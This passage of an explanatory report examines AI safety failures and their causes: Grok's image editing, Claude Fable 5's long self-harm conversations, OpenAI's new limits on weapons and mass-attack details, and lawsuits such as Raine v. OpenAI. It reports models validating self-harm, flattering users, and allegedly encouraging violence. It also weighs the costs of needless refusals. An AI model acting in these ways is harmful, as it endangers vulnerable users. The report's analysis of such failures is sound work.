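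The competitors' refusals suggest that xAI could have prevented much of this, but it is less clear that doing so would have required better tuning. A request to put someone in a bikini is harmless if the picture shows a cartoon character or if the user is trying on clothes. The harm depends on who is in the photograph and whether they consented, and the model usually can't tell. A developer can avoid that judgment with a general rule against such edits of real people, which is a policy decision. xAI had chosen to permit more sexual content than its competitors, and X had let people use the editing tool on every public photograph on the network, and neither choice depended on how well the model followed its rules.

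### Claude Fable 5 and conversations about self-harm, June 2026

Before releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic found that the model did not always respond appropriately in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. For the test, Anthropic's policy experts wrote descriptions of simulated users, with a persona, aims and tactics, and another Claude model played each user. A conversation passed only if Fable 5 responded appropriately throughout. Anthropic reports in the model's system card that 58% (±14 percentage points) of conversations passed without a system prompt, and 96% (±6) passed with the prompt used on claude.ai, its chat service.

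The model did far better on single messages, giving a harmless answer to 99.34% of risky requests even without the prompt. Both results can be true because a whole conversation fails if it contains one poor reply.

The table gives the results for recent Claude models. The first four rows come from the Fable 5 system card, and the others come from the Fable 5.1 card, which Anthropic published in September. Mythos models are not available on claude.ai.

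| Model | Passed without a system prompt | Passed on claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74% (±9) | 82% (±8) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 70% (±13) | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61% (±10) | 85% (±7) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 58% (±14) | 96% (±6) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63% (±10) | 90% (±6) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69% (±9) | 90% (±9) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60% (±14) | 94% (±7) |

Anthropic describes the result without a prompt as a regression from Mythos Preview. The margins of error make this less certain than it sounds. If two results have independent margins m₁ and m₂, the margin for the difference between them is

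√(m₁² + m₂²)

The drop from 70% to 58% is 12 points, with a margin of error of about 19, so it could be chance. The gain from the system prompt is 38 points, with a margin of about 15, so the repair is much better established than the regression. Margins this wide suggest a small test, with about 48 conversations if ±14 points is a 95% interval.

The test also changed. *Section 8*, an outside summary of the earlier Mythos Preview system card, gives that model's score on long self-harm conversations as 94%, but the Fable 5 card gives the same model 70%. Anthropic attributes differences between its cards to routine updates of its evaluations. If the summary is accurate, revising the test changed the score by 24 points, twice the size of the apparent regression.

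The case for a real decline therefore rests partly on what Anthropic's experts saw when they read the conversations. They judged the new model slightly weaker overall than its two predecessors, although it was better at acknowledging hopelessness without agreeing that nothing would change. They noted four problems:

- The model more often suggested substitutes for self-harm, such as drawing on the skin with a red marker. Clinicians disagree about such substitutes, and research has not shown that they reduce the urge.
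- It more often introduced a diagnosis that the user had not mentioned, such as depression.
- It sometimes validated a user's wish to avoid professional help.
- It sometimes validated self-harm as an effective way of coping.

Anthropic rewrote the claude.ai prompt to address all four problems. The new prompt reduced the first two and partly reduced the third, but had less effect on the fourth, possibly because a prompt can easily rule out a specific suggestion, while validation may be only a phrase in an otherwise sympathetic reply. A sentence acknowledging that self-harm brings relief may sound much like the empathy the model has learned to show. Anthropic said it would consider addressing the fourth problem through training in later models.

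The improvement came with a small increase in unnecessary refusals. On claude.ai, Fable 5 refused 0.45% of harmless requests about suicide and self-harm, compared with none without the prompt. Adding a prompt may also help one model and hinder another. In the same card's tests of long conversations about child safety, the claude.ai prompt raised Fable 5's score from 88% to 96%, but Sonnet 4.6 scored 85% with a prompt and 92% without one.

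Companies that build on Anthropic's API, which connects their software directly to the model, do not get this repair automatically. A company making a companion app has to write its own prompt, and Anthropic encourages such companies to add comparable safeguards. This is a good reason to publish the figures both with and without Anthropic's prompt. Anthropic says it tests without the prompt to see the model's underlying tendencies more clearly.

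Researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, thought the company should have been more open about the decline. Their *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* acknowledges that the card reports the weaker results but criticizes it for doing so quietly under a reassuring headline. It adds that OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5 show comparable regressions.

Later models improved little on this test. Without a prompt, Fable 5.1 scored only two points higher than Fable 5, far less than the margin of error. Opus 5, released in July, scored 11 points higher than Fable 5, but this difference could also be due to chance. Anthropic's experts saw more specific improvements in Fable 5.1, which suggested fewer substitutes for self-harm and more often asked users directly whether they were having suicidal thoughts.

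Fable 5.1 still tended to validate self-harm as a way of coping, usually by acknowledging that it can bring relief. These replies always discouraged self-harm and directed the user to other people for support, but Anthropic considers the validation undesirable in any context. The company again added language to the prompt, which again only partly helped. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 9, 2026) highlights gains in coding, reasoning and vision, which don't show how the newest model handles these conversations.

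Of these cases, Fable 5 fits the tuning diagnosis best. The weakness is in the model's learned behavior, and Anthropic says a lasting repair belongs in training. The prompt made up for most of the weakness in one product, which illustrates why a successful repair is not enough to locate the fault.

### ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past attacks, October 2026

On October 30, 2026, OpenAI made a different kind of repair by changing what ChatGPT is supposed to do. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) describes two sets of limits.

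The first restriction applies to everyone. ChatGPT will withhold some details of earlier mass attacks and their perpetrators, even details already published online. It will not reconstruct an attack, including what weapons the attacker used and how they obtained them. It will also avoid detailed comparisons of how much harm different attacks caused. People can still ask how an attack affected a community or how to recognize warning signs.

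The second set applies only to teenagers' accounts. ChatGPT will stop giving teenagers practical information about weapons and security systems, even if the question looks harmless and the account shows no sign of violent intent.

OpenAI also changed the product around the model. ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation automatically if the user seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming someone, and OpenAI may temporarily suspend an account after this happens several times. OpenAI's age prediction system now keeps checking for new signs that a user is under 18. Adults it misclassifies as minors can prove their age through an outside verification service.

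OpenAI did not describe the earlier answers as training failures. If a model told a history student which weapons an attacker had used, it may have followed the old policy correctly, but the same answer would break the new one. A developer that changes its policy in this way raises its existing model's measured failure rate without changing the model. Suppose ChatGPT answers 1,000 questions about past attacks, and 10 of the answers break the old rules. If another 200 contain details that only the new rules forbid, the failure rate rises from 1% to 21%. OpenAI then has to train the model or adjust its instructions to match the new policy, so tuning may be part of the repair even though it did not cause the problem.

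OpenAI also deliberately accepts some needless refusals under these limits. Under the expected-cost rule for refusals, if OpenAI thinks a harmful answer about weapons is 999 times as bad as turning away a curious teenager, the model should refuse once more than one request in 1,000 would lead to harm. The rule for past attacks is stricter, because OpenAI says it applies whatever the user's reason for asking. This loses some of the flexibility of safe completion, but falsely claiming to be doing research or writing fiction should no longer help someone get the details.

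There is little evidence yet about how well the limits work. OpenAI said it would introduce them over the following weeks and publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027. It also reported more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, but that figure doesn't measure how often ChatGPT gave a harmful answer.

### Raine v. OpenAI

The plaintiffs suing OpenAI offer another explanation of permissive output. On their account, a model that goes along with a suicidal or violent user is behaving much as one would expect from the company's product decisions.

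The best-known case is that of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI on August 26, 2025. They claim wrongful death, negligence and strict products liability, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Negligence means a failure to take reasonable care. Strict liability can apply even to a careful company if its product was defective.

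Three of the family's allegations concern decisions outside ordinary tuning. The family alleges that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it to block conversations about self-harm. If this is true, the fault was in the filters. The family also alleges that OpenAI shortened its safety testing of GPT-4o to release the model ahead of a competitor. In October 2025, the family added an allegation that OpenAI had relaxed its policy before Adam's death, replacing an instruction to refuse discussions of self-harm with one to keep the conversation going. In that case the fault would lie in the policy, because even a model tuned to follow it perfectly would have continued talking.

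No court has found these allegations to be true. The first is hard to judge because blocking a song lyric does the user little harm, while ending a conversation with a suicidal person could leave them alone at the worst moment. That risk is one reason OpenAI's policy is for the model to respond with support. A filter could show a crisis line or alert a trained person instead of ending the conversation, but it would still have to recognize the danger first.

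On the day the family sued, OpenAI said in a post about helping people in distress that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". This is close to diagnosing a tuning problem, though one in which the tuning weakens as the conversation continues. In court in November 2025, OpenAI denied that it had caused the death. It argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms, that he had suicidal thoughts long before he used it, and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

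A court could accept both the last point and the family's account. Transluce's audit found that chatbots often encouraged simulated users to seek support and then supplied harmful material in the same reply.

The flattering GPT-4o update cannot have caused Adam's death, because OpenAI released it about two weeks after he died. OpenAI's account of the update is still relevant to the argument about product decisions, since it shows that the company once launched a model despite its own testers' doubts because users liked it. The evidence in the case will have to establish whether anything similar happened with the versions Adam used.

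### Suits over violence and suits by states

Other plaintiffs blame OpenAI's handling of a warning rather than what ChatGPT wrote. In February 2026, a shooter attacked a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Michigan Public (2026) reported in April that plaintiffs in seven suits accused OpenAI of negligence and of providing a dangerously defective version of ChatGPT. They allege that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" and failed to tell the police. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes 30 further complaints, in which students, teachers and others who were present accuse the company's executives of putting its public image ahead of public safety.

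OpenAI has said it banned the account in June 2025 but judged at the time that the activity did not meet its threshold for contacting the police. If the detector worked and people reviewed the account, better tuning of the model would not have changed that decision. The separate claim that ChatGPT was defective depends on what the model told the shooter.

A woman has also sued OpenAI in a Florida federal court, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack. The state of Florida has filed its own suit, which attributes ChatGPT's permissive behavior to product decisions. OpenAI may defend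 itself against the state in a similar way, but it made these arguments in response to the woman's suit, not the state's.

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight more states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) announced suits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the suits share large identical passages because the states coordinated and hired the same lawyers. The suits' similarity is therefore not the result of eight independent investigations. Bernard and Hendrix also note that many of the claims resemble those the states had recently settled with Meta over social media, which fits the view that the states see ChatGPT mainly as a consumer product.

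In November, Oregon's attorney general filed a $2 billion lawsuit over ChatGPT. The state alleges that ChatGPT lacked adequate age checks and parental controls, and that this contributed to the Tumbler Ridge shooting (EconoTimes, *Oregon Attorney General Files $2 Billion ChatGPT Safety Lawsuit*, 2026). Inadequate age checks would be a fault in the product's design, but tuning could also matter if the model gave answers that were unsafe for users of any age.

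### Where the cases stand

Most of the suits over suicide and mental health, including Raine, are now part of one coordinated proceeding in San Francisco. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports that Judge Stephen Murphy ordered the coordination on January 30, 2026, although one of the plaintiffs' lawyers objected. The article counts 13 cases, while MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counts 12 and adds that Murphy paused them until a trial judge could take over.

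The proceeding has grown since. At a July hearing, lawyers expected the number of suits to rise from about two dozen to at least 50, and Swift (2026) wrote in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that the litigation could last for years. Microsoft is also a defendant. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By December 1, there were 33 coordinated suits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The same day, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) described the families as still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

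One of the newest cases involves Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents families suing OpenAI, announced the suit in October along with two others. His father alleges that philosophical conversations with ChatGPT led Mathias to believe that a person of his character was bound to suffer. The father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" (an ancient Greek term for a life well lived) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. If his account is accurate, the warning signs were in the direction the conversation took, and a list of forbidden words or a test with single messages would probably miss them.

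In a related federal lawsuit, the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, alleges that flaws in ChatGPT's design contributed to the deaths. OpenAI asked the court to let the state proceeding go first. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, Judge Richard Seeborg refused, partly because a failure-to-warn claim depends on which risks the company knew about. Those risks may differ between users who harm themselves and users who harm others.

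The plaintiffs in the coordinated cases argue that ChatGPT is unreasonably dangerous, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). A court can rule on that claim without deciding whether tuning was at fault, because a verdict against OpenAI could rest on any part of the product's design, including reward signals, prompts, filters and age checks. The cases may still help to settle the question about tuning if they reveal training records and internal test results that outsiders have not seen.

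The tuning diagnosis and the plaintiffs' reading can also both be true of the same failure. When OpenAI added users' ratings to GPT-4o's training, it changed the tuning by making a decision about what the product should reward. The table lists the layer that the evidence points to in each case, except for the lawsuits, where it lists only what each side claims.

| Case | Faulty layer | Repair |
|---|---|---|
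| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Tuning (the mixture of rewards) and the decision to launch | New system prompt, then a return to the previous version; tests for flattery |
| Grok, July 2025 | System prompt, probably made worse by weak safety tuning | Removal of the instructions |
| Grok, January 2026 | Policy and product design | Limits on who could edit images, then on the edits themselves; only partly effective |
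| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Tuning | New system prompt on claude.ai; one behavior left for later training |
| ChatGPT, October 2026 | Policy | Stricter rules for everyone and further limits for teenagers; results not yet known |
| Raine v. OpenAI | Disputed: the family alleges faults in filters, testing and policy, while OpenAI blames misuse | Retraining, routing to other models and parental controls, all introduced after the family sued |
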